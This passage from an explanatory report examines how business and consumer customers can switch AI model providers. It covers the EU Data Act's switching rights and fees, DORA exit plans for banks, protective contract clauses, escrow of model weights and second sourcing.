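| Time to retrieve data | At least 30 days | Runs to 31 May or later |
| Erasure | After the retrieval period, if the switch succeeded | From 31 May |

During the transition, the provider must give reasonable assistance, take due care to keep the service running, and protect the data. The firm keeps paying its normal fees.

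If the provider shows that 30 days is technically unfeasible, it may take up to seven months, but it has to explain why within 14 working days of the firm's request. The firm can extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks it needs. This right to an extension may be the most useful one in the Act for AI customers. The Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude, and an extension would give the firm time to run both assistants on the same contracts before it relies on the new one.

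The Act helps only customers who want to leave. Windsurf wanted to keep Claude, and the switching rules don't give such customers a right to continued supply. The rules also don't stop a provider from raising its price or retiring a model. If a customer's contract lets the provider choose the model, the provider could probably replace the model during the transition and still supply what it promised.

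### Does renting a model count?

The switching rules apply to "data processing services", which the Act defines much as engineers define cloud computing. The customer gets on-demand access over a network to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources, and can start or stop using them with little help from the provider. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026) confirms that this includes rented servers, platforms for building software, and finished software used online. The firm's assistant is finished software, so the Act almost certainly covers it. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in its fact sheet *Switching between data processing services* that the provider can be of any size and based anywhere, as long as it serves customers in the EU.

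It is less certain that the Act covers access to a bare model through an API, because neither Articles 23 to 31 nor the Commission's guidance on them mentions AI models. But a typical API fits the definition well, because a developer can open an account in minutes, send one request or a million, and pay only for what it uses, on hardware shared with other customers. The Act's preamble also counts software and applications among computing resources.

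The European Commission's guidance distinguishes customers who use a data processing service "as such" from those who use something the service makes possible, like listening to music. A provider could use this distinction to argue that the rules don't apply to it, because a developer buys answers just as a listener buys songs. The analogy seems weak for businesses, since a listener receives someone else's recording, while a developer sends in its own data for processing and builds a product on the result.

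Most model APIs therefore probably qualify. The case is stronger if the customer also stores files or fine-tunes models with the provider, and weaker if the provider reserves a separate copy of the model for one customer or manually approves each increase in capacity. Legal discussion of the switching rules includes AI services, as in Götz's (2026) talk *SaaS, IaaS & AIaaS*, which put them alongside online software and rented infrastructure. The Commission's guidance would not settle whether model APIs qualify even if it covered AI, because the Commission states that the guidance is not an official position.

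The answer also matters to customers who don't use an API themselves. If the firm's software supplier rents its model from an AI company, and the Act covers that rental, the supplier can use the Act to leave the AI company and must give the firm the same rights to leave the supplier.

### What the firm can take with it

The Act lets customers take two kinds of material when they switch. *Exportable data* is a customer's input and output data, plus the metadata generated by its use of the service, but not the trade secrets or intellectual property of the provider or a third party. This is broader than individuals' right to data portability under the GDPR, which excludes data that a company infers. *Digital assets* are items, such as applications and settings, that the customer has a right to use independently of the contract it is leaving.

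The Act doesn't classify the parts of an AI service, so the table applies its definitions to the firm's assistant.

| Item | Likely status | How certain? |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and other documents the firm uploaded | Exportable data | Clear |
| Prompts and standing instructions written by the lawyers | Exportable data | Clear |
| The provider's own hidden instructions to the model | Excluded as a trade secret | Fairly clear |
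| Logs of requests and answers | Exportable data | Clear for the content, less so for technical records that reveal the provider's systems or security |
| Search index of the firm's documents | Perhaps exportable data | Unsettled |
| Parameters of the fine-tuned model | Probably excluded | Unsettled |
| Examples used for fine-tuning | Exportable data | Clear |
| Agent settings, such as permissions and linked tools | Digital assets | Fairly clear for the settings, but not for the provider's software that carries them out |

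The uncertainty about the search index matters little. An AI search index usually stores each passage as a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The firm could argue that those numbers come from its own documents, and the provider could argue that they reveal how its software works. But a rival's search system generally can't use numbers that a different model produced, so the firm would build a new index from the documents anyway.

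More is at stake with the fine-tuned parameters, which the firm can claim as output it helped to generate because it supplied the examples. The provider will answer that the parameters consist almost entirely of its own model, and under Article 30 providers need not hand over trade secrets. But Article 25 allows a provider to withhold data about its internal workings only if this does not "impede or delay" the switch, and losing the fine-tuned model would delay the firm. A court would probably still side with the provider, since otherwise anyone who paid for a little fine-tuning could demand a copy of a model that was very expensive to develop.

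Some fine-tuning methods store the changes in a small separate file. The customer has a better claim to that file than to the full model, but the file is useless without the model it modifies. With an open-weight model, the customer could get both, because the licence already lets it use the model. A customer that wants to keep its fine-tuning is better off choosing an open-weight model and getting a written right to the result.

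The exclusion may also affect what the provider must delete. After the switch, the provider must delete the firm's exportable data and digital assets. If the fine-tuned parameters are neither, the provider could argue that the Data Act lets it keep a model trained on the firm's work. The firm should therefore add a separate contract term that requires the provider to delete that model.

Providers must give customers a contract they can read before signing, and it must list every category of data that customers can take with them and every category the provider withholds as a trade secret. The firm can therefore compare five bidders' lists while all five are still competing for its business.

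### Who must help the new service match the old one

The Act's most ambitious idea is "functional equivalence", which means that after a customer switches, the new service gives a "materially comparable outcome in response to the same input" for features that both services offer. That would be a demanding test for AI, because two good models can review the same contract and flag different clauses.

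But only providers of basic infrastructure, such as servers, storage and networks, have to help customers reach functional equivalence. They must take reasonable measures, such as supplying documentation, technical support and tools, but according to the Commission's guidance, no provider has to rebuild a customer's service on a rival's systems. The company that provides the firm's ready-made assistant does not owe it this help, though a company that rented it servers to run an open-weight model would.

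Providers of platforms and finished software have lighter duties. They must offer open interfaces free of charge, with enough information for other companies to write software that connects to them. Once the Commission lists a technical standard for their type of service, they have at least 12 months to comply with it. Until then they must export the customer's data in a structured, commonly used, machine-readable format.

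The Act thus gives the most help to customers who rent servers, whose move was already the easiest because one company's server works much like another's. Limiting the old provider's responsibility in this way is sensible, because it can't see inside a rival's model or make that model behave like the old provider's. But it leaves AI customers to do most of the adapting themselves.

The type of service the firm switches to could also limit its rights. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Data processing services and provider switching* that the rules apply only when the old and new services are of the same type, meaning that they share a main purpose, a delivery model and main functions. A move from one legal assistant to another would qualify, but a move to a bare model, around which the firm would write its own software, might not. A move to the firm's own machines would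 qualify because the Act covers that separately.

The second limit is that providers of custom-built services can still charge for switching and don't have to ensure functional equivalence. A service counts as custom-built if the provider built most of its main features for one customer and doesn't sell it generally. The provider must still allow the customer to leave and export its data. An ordinary assistant with some fine-tuning is unlikely to count as custom-built, because most of its features are the same for everyone. The switching rules don't apply at all to test versions that a provider offers only for evaluation and for a limited time. AI companies release many features as previews, and a firm that builds its work around one may have none of these switching rights.

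### The fees that end and the penalties that remain

Until 12 January 2027, a provider may pass on the direct costs of a switch to the customer, including "egress" fees for transferring data out of its systems. After that date, it may not charge for the work the Act requires. The customer still pays its normal service fees until the contract ends, as well as its own migration costs (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU cloud switching fees end in January*).

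A customer that uses two providers side by side can also still face transfer fees, though only at cost, while a customer that switches outright does not. Stevens (2026), in *What the Data Act Actually Changes on 12 January 2027*, lists these fees among the charges that remain after the deadline. The Commission's reason is that a customer who leaves moves its data once, while one who uses two clouds may move data between them constantly.

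The biggest cloud companies, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, all stopped charging transfer fees to departing customers in early 2024, before the deadline. In September 2025 Google also made transfers free for European and British customers who use its cloud alongside another provider's.

For most users of AI assistants, these fees were never the obstacle to switching. At 9 cents a gigabyte, moving the firm's 200 gigabytes of documents would cost $18, while moving a film archive of 5 million gigabytes would cost $450,000.

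Early termination penalties matter more to the firm. The Act lets providers offer fixed-term contracts and charge a "proportionate" penalty when a customer leaves early, but it doesn't specify how to calculate that penalty or whether a provider may reclaim past discounts.

Providers have a fair argument for charging a penalty when a customer leaves early. Suppose the firm signs for three years at $60,000 a year, $6,000 a year less than a one-year contract. If it could leave after one year without a penalty, it would get the discount without keeping the commitment, and providers would soon stop offering such discounts. A penalty of $6,000 would put both sides where a one-year contract would have left them. A penalty of half the remaining fees would be $60,000, and few customers would pay that to leave. The discount already received, plus any set-up costs the provider has not yet recovered,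 seems a reasonable measure of "proportionate".

American regulators went further with toll-free numbers, when they let customers cancel existing contracts.

### How much of the $120,000 disappears

In the earlier examples, switching cost the firm $120,000, of which $70,000 went on prompts, tests and fine-tuning and $30,000 on code. Suppose the remaining $20,000 is split equally between exporting data and getting security and legal approval. The savings here are rough guesses, in thousands of dollars.

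| Part of the cost | Without the Act | With the Act | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tests and fine-tuning | 70 | 70 | The old provider need not adapt them to a new model |
| Code | 30 | 25 | Free interfaces and documentation save some work |
| Getting data out | 10 | 2 | The provider exports it in a usable format at no charge |
| Security and legal approval | 10 | 10 | The firm must still check the new provider |
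| Total | 120 | 107 | |

Spread over three years, the $13,000 saving lowers the most the provider can add to its yearly price from $40,000 to about $36,000. A $60,000 termination penalty would be more than four times that saving.

The table understates the Act's value in one respect. Without the Act, a provider could wait until the firm had decided to leave, when it was most exposed, and then demand $50,000 for a copy of the firm's documents or take a year to supply them. The Act removes most of this hold-up risk, so a customer can estimate the cost of leaving before it signs. But what lawyers have learned about one model's mistakes may still not apply to a rival's model, and the rival's model may still be worse.

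### Security and intellectual property

Providers can reasonably worry that a bulk export will expose confidential material, either through a careless transfer or because somebody has impersonated the customer. Squire Patton Boggs, which advises businesses on the Act, argues that the rules interact unpredictably with cybersecurity and confidentiality duties. The Act addresses part of this by requiring providers to keep data secure during the move and letting them withhold data that would expose weaknesses in their own systems. But a provider that lets a customer download ordinary documents every day would struggle to justify refusing to export them on security grounds.

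The intellectual property objection is strongest for model parameters, because a supplier may invest less in improvements if customers have a right to them. The trade-secret exclusion largely resolves this objection.

The Act's treatment of logs is less clear. The firm has a right to export the assistant's answers, and a rival provider could use thousands of them to train its own model to review contracts the same way. AI companies often forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. The firm could argue that such a term is a contractual obstacle to switching, which Article 23 prohibits. The provider could reply that the firm can still export the answers, and that the term restricts only how they are used afterwards. The provider's reading fits the words of the Act better, but it would make the logs less useful to the firm's new provider.

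### National enforcement and a stalled amendment

National authorities enforce the Act and each country sets its own penalties, so countries may differ in how quickly they act and how much they fine. The Commission coordinates and publishes guidance but does not lead enforcement. The firm would complain to the authority in Ireland, which would have to work with its counterpart if the provider were based in another member state. A customer in the middle of a move needs an answer within weeks, so much may depend on whether authorities use the temporary orders the Act encourages.

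In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. For contracts dating from before 12 September 2025, the proposal would relax the switching rules for custom-made services and for services from small and medium-sized providers. It would also confirm that those smaller providers may charge early termination penalties. According to Taylor Wessing, the relaxed rules would not cover basic infrastructure, and the ban on switching charges would still apply.

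Simmons & Simmons' *Digital Omnibus Update* reports Commission staff estimates that the changes would save businesses about €1 billion on custom-made contracts and €500 million on smaller providers' contracts. Some of that saving would be at the expense of customers who lost a right to leave. A draft opinion for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) accepts the case for helping small providers but warns that broad exemptions "risk weakening portability rights".

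By June 2026 cloud switching had become one of the main disputes over the package, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the package would clarify that providers covered by the switching rules may charge early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts, but would not resolve other uncertainties in the Act.

None of these changes had become law by early December 2026. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The Parliament then paused its own negotiations because its largest group was divided, according to the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*. The ban on switching charges was therefore still due to start on 12 January. Even if enacted, the changes would not affect a contract the firm signed after September 2025.

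### Britain's narrower approach

A firm in London has no such right, because the Act covers only services to customers in the EU. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found much the same problem in its investigation of cloud services, which ended in July 2025. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year, partly because of transfer fees and technical differences between clouds. The CMA did not find that discounts for committed spending harmed competition, which gives some support to providers' defence of fixed-term deals.

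The CMA's inquiry group recommended that the authority investigate whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status", but ordered no changes itself. A finding that they have this status would allow the CMA to write rules of conduct for them. Such rules could be more precise than the Data Act, and a single regulator would enforce them, but they would bind only those two companies.

A London firm that rents its assistant from a start-up would have to negotiate its own right to leave. It could borrow from the European Commission's standard clauses for cloud contracts, which cover exit, termination and changes to the terms. These clauses are voluntary even in the EU, so the firm would have to get the start-up to accept them before signing.

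## Bank exit plans and contract clauses that protect a customer

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have a plan for leaving any critical technology supplier they depend on. The Data Act gives customers a right to switch, whereas DORA obliges financial firms to make sure they can switch and to get certain promises from their suppliers in writing. Customers in other industries can ask for similar promises, but a supplier can comply with the wording of most of them and still make the deal worse.

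### What a bank must plan and put in writing

Suppose an Irish bank rents an AI model to screen payments for fraud. Before signing, it must consider how hard the supplier would be to replace. Article 28 also requires it to keep a register of all its technology contracts, and to make sure it can end each one in four situations:

- The supplier seriously breaks the law or the contract.
- Something changes that could affect the service, including the supplier's own situation.
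- The supplier proves weak at managing technology risk, especially at protecting data.
- The contract prevents the authorities from supervising the bank properly.

The list does not include a price rise. The bank could probably invoke the second item if the supplier withdrew the model or a new owner cut back support.

Fraud screening is a critical function, so the bank also needs an exit plan. The plan must let the bank leave its provider without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or giving its clients worse service. The bank has to identify alternatives, work out how to move the data and the work, and test the plan.

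Article 30 requires every technology contract to include minimum notice periods and a promise to return the data in an accessible format. For critical functions, the bank must also get precise performance targets, audit rights, and an "adequate transition period" in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves.

DORA requires the supplier to help after a technical incident either free of charge or at a price agreed in advance, but it doesn't limit what the supplier can charge during that transition period, when the bank is most exposed. If the bank pays $200,000 a month and needs eight months to move, a supplier that doubled its fee would collect an extra $1.6 million. The bank should therefore agree on the transition price before it signs the contract.

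The Act leaves open what counts as a sufficient test. Staff might notice an out-of-date phone number by reading through the plan together, but they would have to send a week of real payments through a second model to learn that it blocks twice as many honest customers. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* reports Copla's warning that most institutions think a termination right and a notice period are enough. The Pentagon's experience supports Copla's point, since the department could order Claude's removal in a day but took seven months to complete it.

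These duties depend on how the bank classifies the work. A bank needs no exit plan for a model that drafts internal emails. If staff gradually start using the model to approve loans, the bank has to notice that it now serves a critical function, and by then the bank may already depend on it.

### What supervisors have found so far

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks. Its report *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025) found that 82% of the critical functions banks had outsourced to external suppliers would be difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Of these functions, 95% would also be difficult or impossible to bring back in-house. Banks therefore had no easy way to do either for about 78% of the critical functions they had outsourced to external suppliers.

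The figures come from the banks' own registers, cover all outsourcing rather than just AI, and date from the end of 2023, before DORA applied. They still give reason to doubt that an untested exit plan would allow an orderly departure from services that the banks themselves rate as hard to leave.

Supervisors have begun to check banks' exit plans. KPMG's *OSIs update for 2026* says that inspectors in Spain, Germany, Belgium and Greece have looked at exit strategies, among other things. In March 2026 the ECB told banks to close their remaining gaps promptly and said it would carry out on-site checks of how they manage technology suppliers. Neither the ECB nor the national supervisors appear to have published how many exit plans would work.

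In December 2025 the German supervisor, BaFin, issued guidance that places AI systems under banks' existing DORA procedures, according to Jones Day's *BaFin's expectations for ICT risk management and the use of AI* (2026). The guidance includes a worked example of an institution that runs an assistant based on a large language model.

A plan that works for one bank may fail if many banks need it on the same day. Suppose ten banks use the same AI model and all name the same rival as their fallback, but the rival has spare capacity for only three. Each bank could test its plan separately and pass, yet seven would have no fallback if the first supplier failed. Only a joint exercise would reveal the shortage. In research published in November 2026, the ECB warned that reliance on a few AI providers could spread shocks through the financial system (EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose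 risks to financial stability* (2026)). It has also called for collective contingency planning and regular tests (EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026)).

### No specialist AI developer is on the critical list

DORA also lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities oversee suppliers directly if many financial firms depend on them. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies as critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that they drew on banks' registers of contracts and assessed how important each supplier was and how easily customers could replace it. The list, which PwC Legal reproduces, includes Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

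Officials said at a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria for designation in future, but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who helps direct DORA oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining. The companies may expect oversight to reassure banks that hesitate to rely on them. The criteria also count indirect reliance, so a bank that uses Claude through Amazon adds to the case for designating Anthropic.

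Designation would let an overseer inspect the supplier, assess whether customers can move their data and applications elsewhere, and recommend changes to the supplier's terms. The overseer couldn't fine a supplier simply for rejecting its advice. But it could charge up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day that the supplier withholds information, blocks an inspection or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation. A company with annual sales of $36.5 billion would pay up to $1 million a day for at most six months. As a last resort, Article 42 lets national supervisors order banks to stop using the supplier, and the banks would then have to carry out their exit plans at short notice.

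Britain has a similar regime. It designated companies from the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups as critical to the financial system from 13 July 2026, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*.

### Six clauses and how a supplier can get round them

The law firm from the earlier example has no regulator to demand terms for it, so its protection depends on its contract. The table lists the clauses it might ask for.

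| Clause | What it stops | How the supplier can comply and still worsen the deal | What the firm must prove in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price cap | A higher price per token or per user | Use more tokens per answer, or lower the usage limits | The agreed price and the invoices |
| Fixed model version | Replacement with a different model | Run the same model more slowly, or add stricter filters | Test results from before and after |
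| Notice of withdrawal | Sudden retirement | Stop fixing faults during the notice period | The date of the notice |
| Limit on new usage rules | A ban on work the firm relies on | Read the old rules more strictly, or train the next model to refuse | The old rules, and logs of requests that used to work |
| Transition help | A sudden cut-off, or refusal to hand over the firm's work | Assign inexperienced staff, or hand over poor records | What the supplier owed, and by when |
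| Escrow | Loss of the product if the supplier fails | Deposit an old or incomplete copy | That an agreed release event took place |

A cap on the price per token is the easiest clause to enforce, but it is also one of the easiest for a supplier to get round. In the earlier example, a contract review cost 50 cents when the model wrote 2,000 tokens. If a new version reasons for longer and writes 8,000, the review costs 80 cents, which is 60% more at the same price per token. A cap on the cost per review would prevent this, but the supplier could still save money by using a weaker model.

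A decline in quality is much harder to prove. Suppose the firm checks 400 contracts at signing and finds that the assistant handles 92% of them correctly. A year later it checks another 400 and gets 88%. Even if the assistant had not changed, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in 17, and the supplier's expert would say so in court. With 1,000 contracts in each batch, the same gap would appear by chance less than one time in 300.

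Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) suggests agreeing on test cases and minimum scores in advance, because an AI system's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The customer would then need to prove only that the assistant scored below, say, 90% on an agreed test of 1,000 contracts, not what the supplier had changed. Mayer Brown also recommends securing access to logs and the identity of each model version, both during the contract and for some time afterward. Otherwise, the supplier would hold most of the evidence.

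A firm can easily prove whether a supplier gave notice of withdrawal, but it should not treat a policy on the supplier's website as a contract term. OpenAI gave less notice for GPT-4o than its policy promises, and Anthropic has shortened the notice period it generally promises. The clause should also specify what the supplier owes during the notice period, since OpenAI intended to withhold new models from Cursor during that time.

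Suppliers have good reasons to refuse a complete freeze on usage rules. A new law may forbid some use, or the supplier may discover that its model gives dangerous answers. A reasonable compromise would allow new restrictions for those reasons, require notice of all others, and let the firm leave without penalty and recover any prepaid fees. But the next model could refuse the firm's immigration cases without any change in the rules, so the clause has to cover what the model will do as well as what the supplier permits.

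Transition help works best when the contract lists what the supplier will hand over. Mayer Brown's list includes prompts, settings, test cases, custom code, operating instructions and training materials. Its advice concerns integrators, which build AI systems for customers using other companies' models. A customer can become locked in to an integrator too. Mayer Brown notes that an integrator may prefer a model because the integrator has an alliance with its developer. It recommends that the contract include a right to move to another model if the developer's prices, terms or performance change materially.

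### When breaking the promise is cheaper than keeping it

Winning in court may not help the firm much. According to Mayer Brown, integration agreements often exclude indirect losses and cap liability for other losses based on the fees. Suppose the law firm pays $60,000 a year, its contract caps damages at one year's fees, and the supplier has promised to keep an old model running. If the supplier withdraws the model anyway, the firm spends $120,000 on moving but recovers at most $60,000. The supplier therefore gains by breaking the promise whenever keeping it would cost more than $60,000, even though moving costs the firm $120,000.

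A higher cap for this one promise would fix the problem, as would a fixed payment for early withdrawal, which the firm could collect without proving its loss. Common-law courts may refuse to enforce a payment far out of proportion to the interest it protects, so the firm should keep the estimate of the $120,000 that it made at signing.

Mayer Brown advises customers to settle exit terms fully at signing, "when the company has leverage". This advice reflects Williamson's fundamental transformation, in which a customer loses bargaining power once it depends on a particular supplier. It also implies that the customer firm should expect to pay for these terms. If the customer firm sees a one-in-ten chance each year that its supplier will force it to move, full protection is worth about $12,000 a year.

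### Escrow of model weights

In ordinary software escrow, the supplier deposits its source code with a third party, which releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. Morgan Lewis' *Digital Dependency and Key Considerations in Outsourcing Deals* lists "source code escrow or contingency access arrangements" among the protections for customers that depend on a supplier's AI.

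Escrow of an AI model would also need to cover its weights, because the source code can't produce useful answers without them. Besides the weights, the law firm would need the software that runs them, the filters and instructions that shape the answers, suitable hardware and a licence to use it all. The escrow agent should regularly run the deposited copy on the firm's test cases, because otherwise nobody would know whether it worked until the firm needed it.

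The event that triggers release matters as much as the deposit. A bankruptcy filing is easy to prove because it is public, but if the clause instead refers to "a material failure to support the product", the firm may spend months arguing over whether that has happened while its lawyers work without the assistant. The licence should also start on the day of signing, because American bankruptcy law generally lets a customer that already holds a licence to intellectual property keep using it after a bankrupt supplier abandons the contract.

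A leading developer would be reluctant to let a copy of its weights be stored elsewhere. The weights cost a great deal to produce, a thief could copy them in a single file transfer, and every extra storage site gives thieves another target. A model with safeguards that the developer maintains could also become more dangerous in other hands. These objections are strong for a 60-lawyer firm but weaker for a cloud company that already runs the model securely. The developer could authorise that company to keep serving existing customers for a year if the developer failed or withdrew the model. Customers would keep a working service, which most of them need more than a copy of the weights, and the weights would stay where they are. The arrangement would not protect customers from a price rise unless the authorisation also fixed the developer's fee.

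### Why a seller might invite a competitor

A supplier can protect its customers more thoroughly by licensing a rival to make the same product, a practice called second sourcing. The supplier gives up some of its future power over customers so that they are willing to commit now.

IBM's first personal computer, launched in 1981, used Intel's 8088 processor. IBM did not want to rely on one manufacturer, and Intel licensed Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) to make compatible chips. The two companies signed a ten-year technology exchange agreement in 1982.

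The economists Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini explained the logic in a 1988 paper, *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*. In a simplified example, a buyer must spend 30 preparing to use a chip, which will then be worth 100 to it. The chip costs 40 to make. Once the buyer has spent the 30, a sole supplier can charge 100. The buyer foresees a loss of 30 and never starts, so the supplier earns nothing.

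Now suppose the supplier licenses a rival for a royalty of 25 per chip. The rival's total cost is 40 + 25 = 65, and competition brings the price down to about that level. The buyer gains 100 − 65 − 30 = 5, so it goes ahead. The supplier is better off with a competitor than without one, because it now earns 25 whether it makes the sale itself or collects the royalty.

Andrea Shepard's 1987 paper, *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies*, shows why a supplier's promise to charge 65 may not protect the buyer as well as a second source does. Buyers also care about quality, such as prompt delivery, which a contract may not be able to specify. If the supplier charged 65 but let deliveries slip until the chip was worth only 90, the buyer would end up 5 worse off than if it had never started. With two manufacturers, the buyer could avoid this kind of harm, which is the hardest to prove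 in court, by buying from the one that delivered on time.

Intel's later conduct shows the limits of this protection. When Intel launched the 386 processor in 1985, it kept the design to itself. Computer makers and software companies had already built around its chips, so it had less need to reassure them. AMD took the dispute to arbitration in 1987 but did not sell its own version until 1991, so buyers waited more than five years for a second source. The arbitrator ruled in 1992 that Intel had failed to act in good faith, and California's Supreme Court upheld the award in 1994. A customer that wants lasting protection therefore needs the licence to cover later generations of the product, and the supplier will be least willing to grant that once those generations arrive.

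### One model sold through several clouds

Anthropic sells Claude directly and through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. This resembles second sourcing and gives customers some of the same benefits. If Anthropic's own service fails or Anthropic closes the law firm's account, the firm may be able to buy Claude elsewhere, though Windsurf could not get enough capacity this way.

But AMD could make chips in its own factories and compete on price, whereas the clouds all sell Claude at the same price. Anthropic also decides what the next version will be like and has a say in how customers may use it. The clouds do set their own dates for retiring models, so a customer may gain some time. A bank that names Amazon as its supplier of Claude and Google as its fallback has prepared for a failure at Amazon, but not for a dispute with Anthropic. DORA requires banks to consider whether their suppliers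 are closely connected, and Amazon and Google should not count as two independent sources of Claude.

Competing hosts of an open-weight model come closer to the arrangement Farrell and Gallini described. The developer of a closed model could approximate it by licensing a cloud company to run one version for five years at a fixed royalty, with the cloud company setting its own price. The developer would have most reason to offer this when customers were holding back for fear of dependence. While customers keep building on its models anyway, it has less reason to do so, as was the case for Intel in 1985.

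### Who can get these terms

A customer's bargaining power before signing depends on how much business it brings, how many suppliers want that business, and how long it can wait. A large bank has all three advantages. The law firm has several suppliers to choose from, but its $60,000 a year may not justify the cost of a special contract. If each side spent $15,000 on lawyers, negotiation would use up $30,000 of the $36,000 that full protection is worth to the firm over three years. The supplier would also have to keep track of what it had promised each of its thousands of customers.

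DORA gets round this problem for financial firms by making them all ask for much the same terms. A small insurer could not win a transition period by threatening to leave, but a supplier that refuses to offer one can't properly serve critical functions at any EU financial firm. Once a supplier has drafted such terms for banks, offering them to other customers costs less. The law firm can ask for the bank version of the contract, which is an easier request than a new clause.

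Firms can also buy together. If a bar association negotiated for 500 firms of this size, the $30,000 in legal costs would come to $60 each, and the supplier would be competing for $30 million a year. The association could also run the quality tests, using far more contracts than any member could check alone. Competition law generally allows small buyers to purchase jointly, though a group big enough to dominate the market might violate it. The members would also have to avoid all choosing the same fallback if it couldn't serve them all.

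The novelist who lost GPT-4o can't negotiate a contract with the provider, so any protection has to come from standard terms and consumer law. The EU's 2019 directive on digital content lets a company change a continuing digital service only if the contract gives a valid reason. If the change causes more than minor harm, the consumer can normally cancel free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost. That gives a company some reason to keep an old model available. But the right to cancel adds little for someone who pays by the month and could have left anyway.

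A minimum notice period in ChatGPT's consumer terms would help the novelist more. No single subscriber could get OpenAI to add one, but EU law lets consumer organisations ask a court to stop a company from using unfair standard terms. If an organisation showed that a term letting OpenAI withdraw a model at two weeks' notice was unfair, OpenAI would have to change it for every consumer the ruling covered, including those who never complained.
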